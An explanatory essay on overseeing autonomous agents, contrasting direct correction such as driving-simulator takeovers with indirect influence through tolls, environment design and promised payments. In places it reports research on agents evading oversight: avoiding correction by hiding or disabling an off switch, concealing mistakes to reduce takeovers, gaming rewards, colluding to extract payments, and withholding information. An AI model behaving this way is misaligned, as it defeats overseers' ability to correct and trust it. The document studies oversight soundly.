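# Indirect human influence as a way to oversee autonomous agents

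## Two ways to oversee an agent: correcting it or changing what it meets

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions over many steps, without a person approving each one. Delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents that run on language models are examples. Overseeing such an agent means trying to keep its behaviour acceptable while it works. People can do this by correcting the agent itself. They can also leave the agent alone and change what it meets, such as the payments on offer, its surroundings or the other agents around it.

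A hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the upper floors. It keeps taking its quickest route, through a busy ward, where nurses have to step around it. Staff can press its stop button, steer it by hand or have engineers retrain it. They can also lock the ward door at busy hours, charge the robot's account for each crossing, or block its way with a second robot that the hospital does command. The hospital is the overseer and the delivery robot is the target agent. Stopping, steering and retraining are direct correction, because they act on the robot's actions or on how it chooses them. The door, the charge and the second robot are indirect influence, because they change the conditions the robot meets but not how it makes decisions.

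Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, make a similar distinction between "system-level" interventions, which modify the AI system, and infrastructure outside it. They compare the first to driver training and the second to traffic lights and roundabouts, and treat the two as complementary.

### The agent as a decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, models what an agent meets as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states (where the robot is, whether the door is open), a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). The agent uses a policy π(a | s) to pick an action in each state. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where the discount factor γ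 (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. A real robot sees the state only through observations such as camera images. When several agents share a space, transitions and rewards depend on all their actions.

| What the hospital does | What changes in the model | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Presses stop, or steers by hand | The action that the robot carries out | Direct correction |
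| Retrains the robot | The policy | Direct correction |
| Locks the ward door | Transitions: heading for the ward no longer leads into it | Indirect influence |
| Charges for each crossing | Rewards | Indirect influence |
| Puts up a "ward busy" sign that the camera can read | Observations | Indirect influence |
| Sends a second robot to stand in the way | Another agent's actions, and through them the transitions | Indirect influence |

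Engineers who edit the reward signal during training are correcting the robot directly, because the edit changes its policy. A hospital that imposes a charge is instead adding to the costs the robot already takes into account.

Several research fields cover the methods in the indirect rows of the table. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) credits Zhang, Chen and Parkes with the idea of environment design, in which an interested party makes a minimal set of changes to the surroundings to affect another agent's decisions. The goal of environment shaping, as in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), is to find changes that let the agent still complete its task but do less harm. The second robot is a controlled agent, and *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that using one works because an intervention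 on one agent changes the dynamics that all the others experience.

Overriding a robot's controls and locking a door can both keep it out of the ward, but they can have very different effects on what the robot learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, represent overrides by adding a rule to the decision process, P_A(a | π, s), which determines the action that actually happens, given the policy and the state. They then examine how different learning algorithms respond to overrides. Q-learning, a standard method, looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action afterwards. P_A does not appear in that equation, so the robot ends up with the policy it would have learned if nobody had ever overridden it. The equation does include the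 transition rule, which determines the state that follows each action. Locking the door changes that rule and lowers the worth of heading for the ward, so the robot learns to go round.

Other algorithms search for the policy that earns the most total reward, taking overrides into account. They treat repeated direct correction as part of their environment, so they have an incentive to avoid it, for instance by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch in advance.

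Indirect influence can also depend on learning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse between two squares, with cheese on the right nine times in ten and ice that sends the mouse the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the cheese is instead on the right only one time in ten, a mouse that knows this goes left and still succeeds 70% of the time, while a mouse that keeps going right succeeds only 30% of the time. Many trained systems are like the second mouse, because their policy stops changing when training ends. A new charge has no effect on a robot whose frozen policy ignores prices. A locked door still keeps that robot out, although it may keep trying to get through.

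### Why people take the indirect route

The most obvious reason is that the hospital can retrain the robot only if it owns the robot or the owner agrees. Companies that build on another firm's language model are in the same position, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) expects most business deployments to include such models. It sets a research goal of developing contracts on a model's inputs and outputs that an overseer can verify without access to the model's internals.

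Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe an emerging layer of the economy in which agents trade faster and in greater numbers than people can directly oversee. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that people understand little of how agents reach their decisions, which makes it hard to know when to step in. Boredom can make oversight fail even when a system is slow. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact.

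Interaction between agents also creates problems that are not the fault of any one agent. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, imagine a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier. The advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Together they breach the barrier even though each stays within its own permissions, so retraining either one would not address the problem.

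Indirect influence still requires some control over the agent's surroundings. The hospital must control the door or have some way to collect the charge. An overseer without such control is no better placed than one with no control over the agent.

### Is setting conditions in advance still oversight?

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the best starting point for deciding whether a locked door can count as oversight or whether oversight requires watching and stepping in. They sort human involvement by its causal role. A person is a gate if the system needs their approval before it can produce anything, and a switch if they can alter what the system would otherwise do unaided. On their account, only switches provide oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this scheme and concludes that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides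 no oversight. A switch can work live, afterwards through periodic review, or beforehand. Baum and Laux call this last mode anticipatory and give the example of emergency braking, where the car brakes too fast for any human correction but a person can adjust the trigger distance ahead of time.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build a philosophical account on that mode. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so she writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects the record and revises the agenda. She might find that each meeting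 the agent declined that week was reasonable to decline, but that most of them were with students who needed supervision, a pattern she could not have seen from any single refusal. They argue that her influence is causal throughout, because she shapes the conditions under which the agent acts, and a different agenda would have produced different behaviour.

That is right, but people can causally influence a system without overseeing it. Whoever put the pharmacy next to the ward also influenced the robot's route. Baum and Laux recognize this problem and name three features that separate anticipatory involvement from ordinary design: it happens while the system is in service, it concerns a specific deployment, and the person can inspect the results and revise. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that an effective overseer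 needs not only the causal power to make a difference, but also enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk.

These tests sort the hospital's options fairly well. Bolting a door once, years ago, is design, but setting its hours counts as oversight if the ward manager checks the crossing log every week and has the authority to change them. The definition of oversight in Gaube and colleagues also allows this, because it requires monitoring and intervening, and the interventions may change the task or the organisation around the AI system as well as the system itself. Indirect influence can therefore be oversight, provided that somebody monitors the results and can act on them.

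Anticipatory oversight is still weaker than a stop button, because nobody corrects the agent between inspections. Baum and colleagues accept this and present the anticipatory mode as a complement to live intervention, with the hand-back conditions linking the two. The law also supports keeping live intervention, since Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act includes overriding an output and halting the system among the abilities that overseers of high-risk AI should have. Baum and colleagues also admit that agendas and inspection records can create an appearance of control with nothing behind it, and that their safeguards expose this problem without preventing it. Their account is normative and reports no experiments. It also sets aside systems in which several agents negotiate with one another, where the indirect route looks most attractive.

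### Permissions, instructions and where the line runs

"Anticipatory" and "indirect" overlap but don't mean the same thing. Baum and colleagues propose implementing the agenda partly through alignment, which shapes the agent's own dispositions, and partly through limits built into its decision-making or placed around it. All of these are set in advance, but only the limits placed around the agent leave its decision-making unchanged. The driver who adjusts the braking threshold also changes the car's policy, however early the adjustment comes.

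Permissions and instructions are harder to classify. Kaptein and colleagues separate them by whether they enforce anything. An instruction in a language model's prompt only makes bad behaviour less likely, while a missing permission removes the action. Here the boundary depends instead on where the overseer acts, because a charge also enforces nothing and is plainly indirect. Chan and colleagues class prompting, like fine-tuning, as work on the system, and count tools as part of the environment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) uses a finer division into model, harness, environment and the person who delegates the task. The harness is the software around the model, including its prompts, memory and credentials, and the paper treats it as part of what causes the behaviour.

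The harness should count as part of the target agent wherever it helps choose or alter the agent's actions. Direct correction then includes an instruction in a robot's configuration, or a filter in its controller that replaces forbidden commands. Indirect influence includes the same instruction on a corridor sign, or a door that does not open for the robot's badge.

Some evidence suggests that it matters in practice whether a limit is placed inside the agent or outside it. *Governable Individuals* (2026) reports tests in which three small open language models learned to refuse certain requests and then faced new cases. The models carried over a general caution that was barely distinguishable from the effect of training on scrambled rules with no usable content. This is a modest result from small models and fourteen scenarios, and stronger models may do better. The paper makes a firmer claim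 about limits enforced by an external verifier, which is that if the verifier is sound, the agent stays within its permissions however wrong its judgement becomes.

### What to ask of a guarantee

That last statement is a guarantee, and how useful it is depends on which agents it covers, what it ensures, how long it holds, and which assumptions it rests on.

The verifier has good coverage, since its guarantee holds for any agent whose actions must all pass through it. But the guarantee is narrower than it sounds. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the data, and ordinary permissions do not cover sequences of actions. The guarantee also holds only if the verifier is sound and nobody finds a way around it. A guarantee based on how a particular model behaved in tests is less durable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* warns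 that a provider can update a model behind an unchanged interface and void such a guarantee without triggering any alarm.

Guarantees about payments and about other agents are usually stated in game-theoretic terms, which a small example can introduce. Every day, two delivery robots from different firms each choose between crossing a hospital ward and taking the longer route around it. Crossing saves a robot four minutes if the other stays out and one minute if both cross. Each minute is worth €1. The hospital announces a fee per crossing. This is a very simple mechanism, meaning a set of rules, fixed in advance, that determines what agents receive for what they report and do.

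| Fee per crossing | Gain from the ward if the other robot stays out | Gain from the ward if the other robot is there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €4 | €1 | Both use the ward |
| €2 | €2 | −€1 | Depends on what each expects of the other |
| €5 | −€1 | −€4 | Both go round |

With a fee of €5, going round is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as the alternative whatever the other robot does. If the robots respond to money, the hospital only needs to know the value of a minute, not what either robot believes about the other.

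With a fee of €2 neither route is dominant, so the hospital has to rely on equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. One robot in the ward and one going round is an equilibrium, because the robot in the ward would lose €2 by leaving and the other would lose €1 by joining it. The same holds with the roles reversed. In a third equilibrium, each robot enters at random two days in three, so both are in the ward on four days in nine. Even if the robots reach an equilibrium, which is itself an assumption, the hospital therefore can't tell how many of them the nurses will meet.

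A no-regret learner needs no such assumption. Over time, it does on average no worse than the best single strategy in hindsight. Suppose the fee is €2 and the other robot was in the ward on 60 of the last 100 days. Crossing every day would have earned 40 × €2 − 60 × €1 = €20, and going round every day would have earned nothing. A robot that earned €15 has a regret of €5, an average of five cents a day. For a no-regret learner, any such average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows.

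If the hospital raises the fee to €5, this property alone is enough to keep the ward nearly clear in the long run. Every crossing is then at least €1 worse than going round, so the average daily regret in euros is at least the share of days on which the robot crosses. If the regret goes to zero, so does that share. The hospital doesn't need to know how the robot learns, but the result holds only in the long run. A robot could cross every day for the first month and its average regret could still go to zero eventually.

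## Direct correction: what people achieve by taking over

Measuring how much an overseer can achieve by taking the controls gives a baseline for judging what indirect influence, such as a toll or a locked door, adds. Driving simulators are a good place to measure this, because a person can take the wheel at any moment and a crash hurts nobody. The agent drives while a person watches. When the person sees trouble coming, they hold down a button and drive until the danger has passed, and the agent learns from the correction during the same session.

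### How an agent learns from takeovers

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) train agents by having people take over when needed, without a reward function. Good driving is hard to express as a reward, and agents tend to exploit whatever the designer left out.

At each step the software records the state s, the agent's proposed action aₙ and the next state. During a takeover it also records the person's action aₕ, which is the only one the car carries out. The software stores takeover steps separately from all other steps and updates the agent using equal numbers of examples from each store. Equal sampling matters because takeovers become rare as the agent improves. Without it, an agent might never master pulling away at the start of a trip, which takes only a few steps, even if the person demonstrates it often.

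The update adjusts a function Q(s, a) that scores each action in each state. In ordinary Q-learning the scores come from rewards. Here the target is +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the person overrode. Training minimises

J = E[(Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₙ) + 1)²] + E[(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²],

where the first average runs over takeover steps and the second over all steps. The second part is the Bellman equation with the reward left out, and it spreads the labels to moments when nobody intervened. If braking before a junction scores 1 and γ is 0.99, the action that led there scores 0.99, and an action ten steps earlier about 0.90. The agent then picks whichever action scores highest. When Peng and colleagues removed this part, the success rate on unfamiliar roads fell from 86% to 22%.

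Peng and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler method, giving the agent a reward of +1 whenever the person drove. The agent learned nothing useful, because it could get the most reward by driving so badly that the person never gave back control. They also couldn't add a matching penalty for the overridden action, because the car never carried it out and the state that would have followed was unknown. Labelling the scores directly solves the problem, since the bad driving that provokes a takeover now scores −1.

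### Getting more out of each takeover

An agent that is about to hit a parked car will probably make the same mistake again a moment later, so a person has to repeat the correction if the method applies it only to the current step. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also applies each correction to the next few predicted steps.

Once a second, the software predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if the agent repeats its current action. It draws this path on the screen, in red if it ends in a collision, so the person can step in before the car is in danger. When they do, the software treats their action as preferred to the agent's in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. With L = 4, every step of a takeover produces five comparisons instead of one. Training makes the preferred action more likely than the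 rejected one in all five states, and also teaches the agent to imitate what the person did.

The assumption gets weaker the further ahead it extends. Steering left may be correct now, but half a second later the car may need to straighten up. But if the horizon L is too short, the comparisons leave out the dangerous states the agent most needs to learn about. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap in expected return between the person and the agent is of order √(δ_train + δ_pref) + δ_dist. δ_train is the error left over from training, δ_pref measures how far the assumed preferences differ from the person's real ones, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the comparisons differ from those the agent visits. A longer horizon lowers δ_dist but raises δ_pref. In their driving tests, the best value was L = 4, or 0.4 seconds.

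### Results on the road

Both teams used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with heavy traffic and obstacles. Peng and colleagues also used the driving simulator CARLA and the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V). Each study recruited five participants aged 20 to 30 with driving licences and video game experience. Participants first had to complete ten successful practice runs. The results below come from tests in which the agent drove without human help.

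| Method and simulator | Who took over | Training steps | Steps under takeover | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy values, MetaDrive with keyboard | People | 40,000 | 14,600 (37%) | 86% of trips completed |
| Proxy values, MetaDrive with gamepad | People | 40,000 | 7,400 (19%) | 92% of trips completed |
| Proxy values, CARLA | People | 24,000 | 6,600 (28%) | 73% of trips completed |
| Proxy values, GTA V | People | 20,000 | 1,200 (6%) | Similar to 300,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning |
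| Predictive preferences, MetaDrive | People | 10,000 | 2,900 (29%) | 76% of trips completed |
| Predictive preferences, MetaDrive | Automated expert | 6,000 | 1,200 (20%) | 80% of trips completed |

The agents learned quickly. Training took 16 minutes in GTA V and 12 minutes (10,000 steps) in MetaDrive. TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with full access to a reward function, completed 70% of MetaDrive trips after a million steps and no CARLA trips. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, also used human takeovers to train physical robots. Within 15 minutes, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned tasks such as avoiding collisions and following a person.

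The safety record is more mixed. With the keyboard, Peng and colleagues counted about 77 crashes during training, against 1,740 for TD3, but TD3 trained for 25 times as long. The rate was 1.9 crashes per thousand steps with a person watching and 1.7 without, although the later part of TD3's run, when it already drove fairly well, presumably lowered its average. With a person watching, the rate was much lower using a gamepad (0.5) or a steering wheel (0.3). So people did prevent crashes when they had good controls, but with the keyboard most of the reduction came from shorter training.

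Automated experts seem to make better overseers than people. Cai and colleagues repeated their MetaDrive comparison using a trained driving program that took over whenever the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. The program drove worse than the human participants, completing 83% of trips compared with their 95%. Yet all seven takeover-based methods tested produced better agents with the program than with people, though some of the differences were small. A likely reason is that the program applies one rule consistently and monitors without a break. Cai and colleagues used only automated experts for their robot-arm tasks, so those results may overstate what a human overseer would achieve.

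In both studies, people took over less often as training went on. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the agent is doing what the person wants, but it could equally mean that the person has stopped paying attention. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trains the agent to minimize takeovers because long supervision exhausts the human. An agent can do this by driving better, but in principle also by making its mistakes harder to notice, which is the incentive Langlois and Everitt describe. The tests without a person therefore matter more than the falling takeover rate.

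### Letting the agent ask for help

Takeover learning needs somebody to watch all the time. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an arrangement in which the agent helps decide when a person should look. They add a control layer on top of a trained policy, which they leave unchanged. At each step the policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, and at the same moment the human chooses to trust or oversee. The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human's correction replaces it.

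The human therefore can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. It gives the human much less control than a nurse with a stop button has, and raises the question of when the agent can be trusted to decide for itself.

Their answer applies to Markov potential games, in which a single function Φ tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. In such a game the expected returns of the two players have the form

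V_agent = Φ(π_agent, π_human) + U_agent(π_human)

V_human = Φ(π_agent, π_human) + U_human(π_agent).

If the agent switches from asking to playing in one state and is better off, its whole gain must come from a rise in Φ, because U_agent depends only on the human's policy, which has not changed. The human receives the same rise, plus any change in U_human. The human therefore can't be worse off if U_human does not fall when the agent asks less. Overman and Bayati call this condition the ask-burden assumption. It would fail for a person who benefits from being asked, such as a trainee who learns from the questions.

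The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then becomes almost trivial, because anything that helps one player helps the other equally. A weaker version still holds if the rewards differ slightly. When each player's reward is within 0.01 per step of a shared one and γ is 0.99, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most 4 units. That is not negligible when the penalty for asking a question is 0.1.

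Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a 10-by-12 grid. They trained a policy to reach a goal and then placed lava at three points on its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so it corrected the policy by choosing randomly among the safe moves. The penalty was 50 units for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. At first, about 15% of test runs (or steps) ended in lava.

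That violation rate fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Over the same training, both players went from intervening about half the time to 28% of the time, mostly near the lava.

The theorem does not rule out a much worse result, in which the agent always plays, the human always trusts, and the agent walks through lava. If the agent alone starts asking, the human still trusts it, so the only change is the 0.1 deducted for asking. If the human alone starts overseeing, the agent still plays, so the human's effort is wasted. Neither gains by deviating alone, so this is also an equilibrium, however large the penalty for lava. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight exists whenever safety is achievable at all, and their training runs found safe behaviour. But the general convergence result for these games guarantees only convergence to some equilibrium,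 which could be the unsafe one.

No people took part in any of these experiments. In a second test, two language models, each with 30 billion parameters, played the agent and the human on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked the simulated human at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones, a reliability that real overseers are unlikely to match.

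### What human overseers miss

Peng and colleagues give a formula for how much depends on the person's attention. Let κ be the share of steps on which the agent does something unwanted and the person fails to step in, ψ the share of steps on which the person takes over, and ε the chance that the person's own action is wrong. The expected discounted number of unwanted actions during training is then at most

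(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ).

Suppose the agent errs on 5% of steps and the person misses one error in five, so κ is 0.01. If the person drives 30% of the time and errs on 2% of those steps, εψ is 0.006. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.6 unwanted actions out of a discounted total of 100. If the person instead misses four errors in five, the limit rises to 4.6.

Recent studies of people who supervise software agents suggest that κ can be large when mistakes are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that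 could not have exposed the problem or misread the evidence they had.

In earlier interviews with 12 regular users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that people check carefully at first and then less and less as the agent keeps succeeding. One participant started checking again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. This decline in checking is a serious problem for takeover learning, which treats every step without a takeover as acceptable. A driver who has stopped paying attention lets an error through and gives the agent no signal to correct it.

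Requiring agents to ask permission before each action does not solve the problem either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people examined a request depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes, and the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue more than preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's remit. Rules they had written in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Setting conditions beforehand therefore does not necessarily solve the problem of inattention, since people can also write poor rules.

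Agents' speed and the volume of their output make direct correction harder still. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely watched agents work. Developers who tried to redirect an agent partway through found this unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Most relied on reviewing the finished code, but there was a lot of it and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. After each fix by the agent, they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. But they were experienced users, and less experienced ones would probably find oversight harder.

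The same constraint is tighter for a driver, because MetaDrive and CARLA advance ten steps a second, which leaves no time to inspect each action before the car carries it out. Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from their agents' driving because participants found jittery cars exhausting to supervise.

Takeovers also scale badly with the number of agents. In the predictive preference study, the person drove for 29% of the steps. At that rate, somebody responsible for ten learning cars would need to drive about three at once while watching the other seven. Tolls are appealing partly because one person can set them for every car in a fleet. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents working together can fail because one withholds information that another needs, which is hard to detect by watching either agent.

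Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who hand over a task get less practice at it, and so become worse at noticing when the agent does it badly. Their position paper draws on decades of research into automation, but the evidence on AI agents specifically is still preliminary. If they are right, the ask-burden assumption looks less secure, because answering the agent's questions may keep experts competent, even when it seems like a nuisance.

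Takeover is also harder to use when the overseer knows less than the agent. Learning from takeovers requires a person who can demonstrate the right action, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to tasks people can't perform. The lava experiment shows that a less capable overseer can still help, since random safe moves were enough to get the agent past the danger. But that overseer always recognised lava, whereas the participants who missed silent defects didn't know there was anything to correct.

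### What direct correction guarantees

The two theorems give quite different guarantees.

| | Takeovers | The Oversight Game |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | Any agent whose controls a person can seize, whether or not it learns | An agent with a fixed underlying policy and a control layer that lets it play or ask |
| What does it ensure? | A limit on unwanted actions, (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ) | If the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the human does not lose |
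| For how long? | While the person is watching | While the rewards keep the required form and the human's policy stays the same |
| On what assumptions? | The person notices nearly every unwanted action, reacts in time and usually knows a better one | The game is a Markov potential game and the ask-burden assumption holds |

The takeover guarantee covers more agents and makes no assumption about their goals. The formula still holds if an agent learns to hide its mistakes, but κ rises, which makes the limit less useful. The guarantee also ends when the person leaves. In the keyboard experiment, the trained agents driving without a person averaged 0.9 crashes per test trip, more than twice the 0.39 that Peng and colleagues recorded when a person did all the driving.

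## Paying agents to change what they do

An overseer often can't fine another firm's agents, change the rules they work under or forbid an action, but it can still promise them money. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) works out how much such an overseer has to spend. Its examples include a network manager who can't change the communication protocol and a broker who can't change the rules of an auction. Sometimes the overseer spends nothing, because a promise can change what agents do without the overseer ever having to pay.

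### A promise that costs nothing

In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, they catch one worth €4 to each of them. A hunter who chooses hare gets €3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone catches nothing.

| A hunter's choice | If the other hunts stag | If the other hunts hare |
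|---|---|---|
| Hare | €3 | €3 |
| Stag, with no promise | €4 | €0 |
| Stag, with €3.10 promised to a lone stag hunter | €4 | €3.10 |

Without the promise, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, but also for both to hunt hare. If q is the chance that the other hunter hunts stag, hunting stag earns €4q on average, which beats the €3 from hare only when q is above 75%. Two hunters with less confidence than that will both hunt hare, and each will earn €1 a day less than if they had both hunted stag.

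Now the overseer promises €3.10 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag becomes the dominant strategy, since it earns €4 instead of €3 if the other hunts stag and €3.10 instead of €3 if not. Both hunters choose it, so neither hunts alone and the overseer pays nothing.

### What a promise costs in general

In the general version, the overseer announces a nonnegative payment Vᵢ(x) to each agent i for each combination of actions x. Agent i then earns its original payoff plus the payment, Uᵢ(x) + Vᵢ(x). Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which some other strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better. The payments implement a set of acceptable outcomes if agents who avoid dominated strategies always reach an outcome in that set. The payments are a k-implementation if the overseer also pays at most k in total in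 every outcome such agents can reach.

For a single target outcome z, the lowest possible k is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where z₋ᵢ means that everyone except i plays their part in z. Each term is the most that agent i could gain by departing from z on its own. The overseer has to match that gain every time. It can promise whatever it likes for other situations, because they don't arise. The price is therefore zero exactly when z is an equilibrium.

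In the hospital example without a fee, paying both robots to stay out of the ward would cost €8 a day, since each could gain €4 by entering an empty ward. Paying just one to stay out would cost €1, its gain from joining the other. The €5 fee kept both out at no cost to the hospital, so being able to charge it saves the hospital €8 a day. The formula also assumes a fixed set of agents, but paying robots to stay away may soon attract more of them.

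The hospital might accept any outcome that puts at most one robot in the ward. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that finding the cheapest promises for a set of acceptable outcomes is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for large games.

They also leave collusion as an open problem, and one of their examples shows why it matters. Two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. If they choose differently, the one with the fast provider earns 6 and the other earns 4. If both choose fast, they earn 3 each, and if both choose slow, they earn 2 each. The overseer promises 10 to the first agent if both choose fast, and 10 to the second if both choose slow. Fast is then the first agent's best choice whatever the second does, and slow is the second's best choice whatever the first does, so they choose differently and the overseer pays nothing. But if the agents can share their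 earnings, they would do better to both choose fast, because they would collect 16 in total (3 + 3 + the promised 10) instead of 10.

Smaller promises prevent this collusion. Promises just above 1 for the first agent and 4 for the second are enough, and at that size the agents lose by colluding. In the stag hunt, the promise should be between €3 and €5. Above €5, the hunters would earn more by deliberately leaving one of them alone and splitting the money.

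Breakdowns also make promises expensive. If each hunter independently fails to join the stag hunt one day in ten, one hunts alone on 18% of days, and the €3.10 promise costs about €0.56 a day.

### Agents that learn

An agent that learns by trial and error may choose a dominated action many times before it stops. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes only that agents are no-regret learners. In its steering problem, agents play the same game for T rounds, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The overseer knows the payoffs, the target equilibrium and a limit R(T) on each agent's total regret. As T grows, the overseer must make play approach the target while its average payment per round goes to zero.

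They measure the distance from the target by the directness gap, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the difference between how often each one occurs and how often it should. If the target is a single outcome, the gap is twice the share of rounds that end in any other outcome.

Suppose each hunter's regret after T days is at most €2√T, which is €200 after 10,000 days. If the overseer promises €3.10, a hunter loses at least €0.10 by choosing hare over stag for a day, so each could choose hare on up to 2,000 days. A promise of €4 raises the minimum loss to €1 and cuts the limit to 200 days. The most the overseer could have to pay rises only from €1,240 to €1,600, because under either promise a hunter who chooses hare while the other hunts stag loses €1. There can therefore be at most 400 days with a lone stag hunter, 200 for each hunter.

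The stag hunt is an easy case because each hunter strictly prefers to hunt stag when the other does. In other equilibria, an agent may be indifferent between its equilibrium action and another action, and compensating it for other agents' departures does not break the tie. Zhang, Farina and colleagues add a small bonus α for every round in which an agent plays its equilibrium action. Any other action then earns it at least α less, so the share of rounds in which it departs is at most R(T)/(αT).

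A larger bonus gets agents to the target faster but costs more. For typical learners, R(T) grows in proportion to √T, and the best compromise is a bonus proportional to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average payment and the directness gap both shrink at that rate, so halving the limits on them takes 16 times as many rounds.

These limits can be loose. With two agents and R(T) = √T, the theorem allows an average payment of 0.18 to each agent after a million rounds, and up to 9% of rounds off target. The theorem holds only on average, so it is a poor safeguard against actions that must never happen.

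### Why a fixed budget fails

If the average payment per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), the total over T rounds still grows as T^(3/4). Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every no-regret learner. In their example, two agents can coordinate on A or on B, and the overseer wants B.

For the first B² rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with payments included. After that, they both play A whenever it is still an equilibrium. The overseer can prevent this only by offering more than half a unit for some other outcome, and the agents then play an outcome that pays that much. The overseer can afford this at most 2B times. With a budget of 100, the agents depart from A in at most 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts, and their regret never exceeds 2√T.

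These agents are contrived, and many real learners would be cheaper to steer. But an overseer that knows only that its agents are no-regret learners can't set a total budget in advance and be sure it will be enough.

### What the overseer can see

An overseer that sees the agents' actions sees everything relevant in a game with a single move, but in a longer game it may not see what they would have done in situations that never came up. For example, a hospital can log that a robot waited at the lift without learning what it would have done at the ward door.

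If the overseer can see whole strategies, it can compensate each agent when others depart from the plan, so that an agent who follows the plan earns as much as if everyone else had followed it too. No payment then needs to exceed three times the largest payoff in the game.

The task is much harder when only the agents' moves are visible, as a longer version of the stag hunt with n hunters shows. Chance determines whether one randomly picked hunter chooses alone or all of them choose in turn until somebody picks hare. The hunters can't tell which is happening. A hunter choosing alone gets ½ for hare and nothing for stag. When they choose in turn, everyone gets 1 if all pick stag and nothing otherwise.

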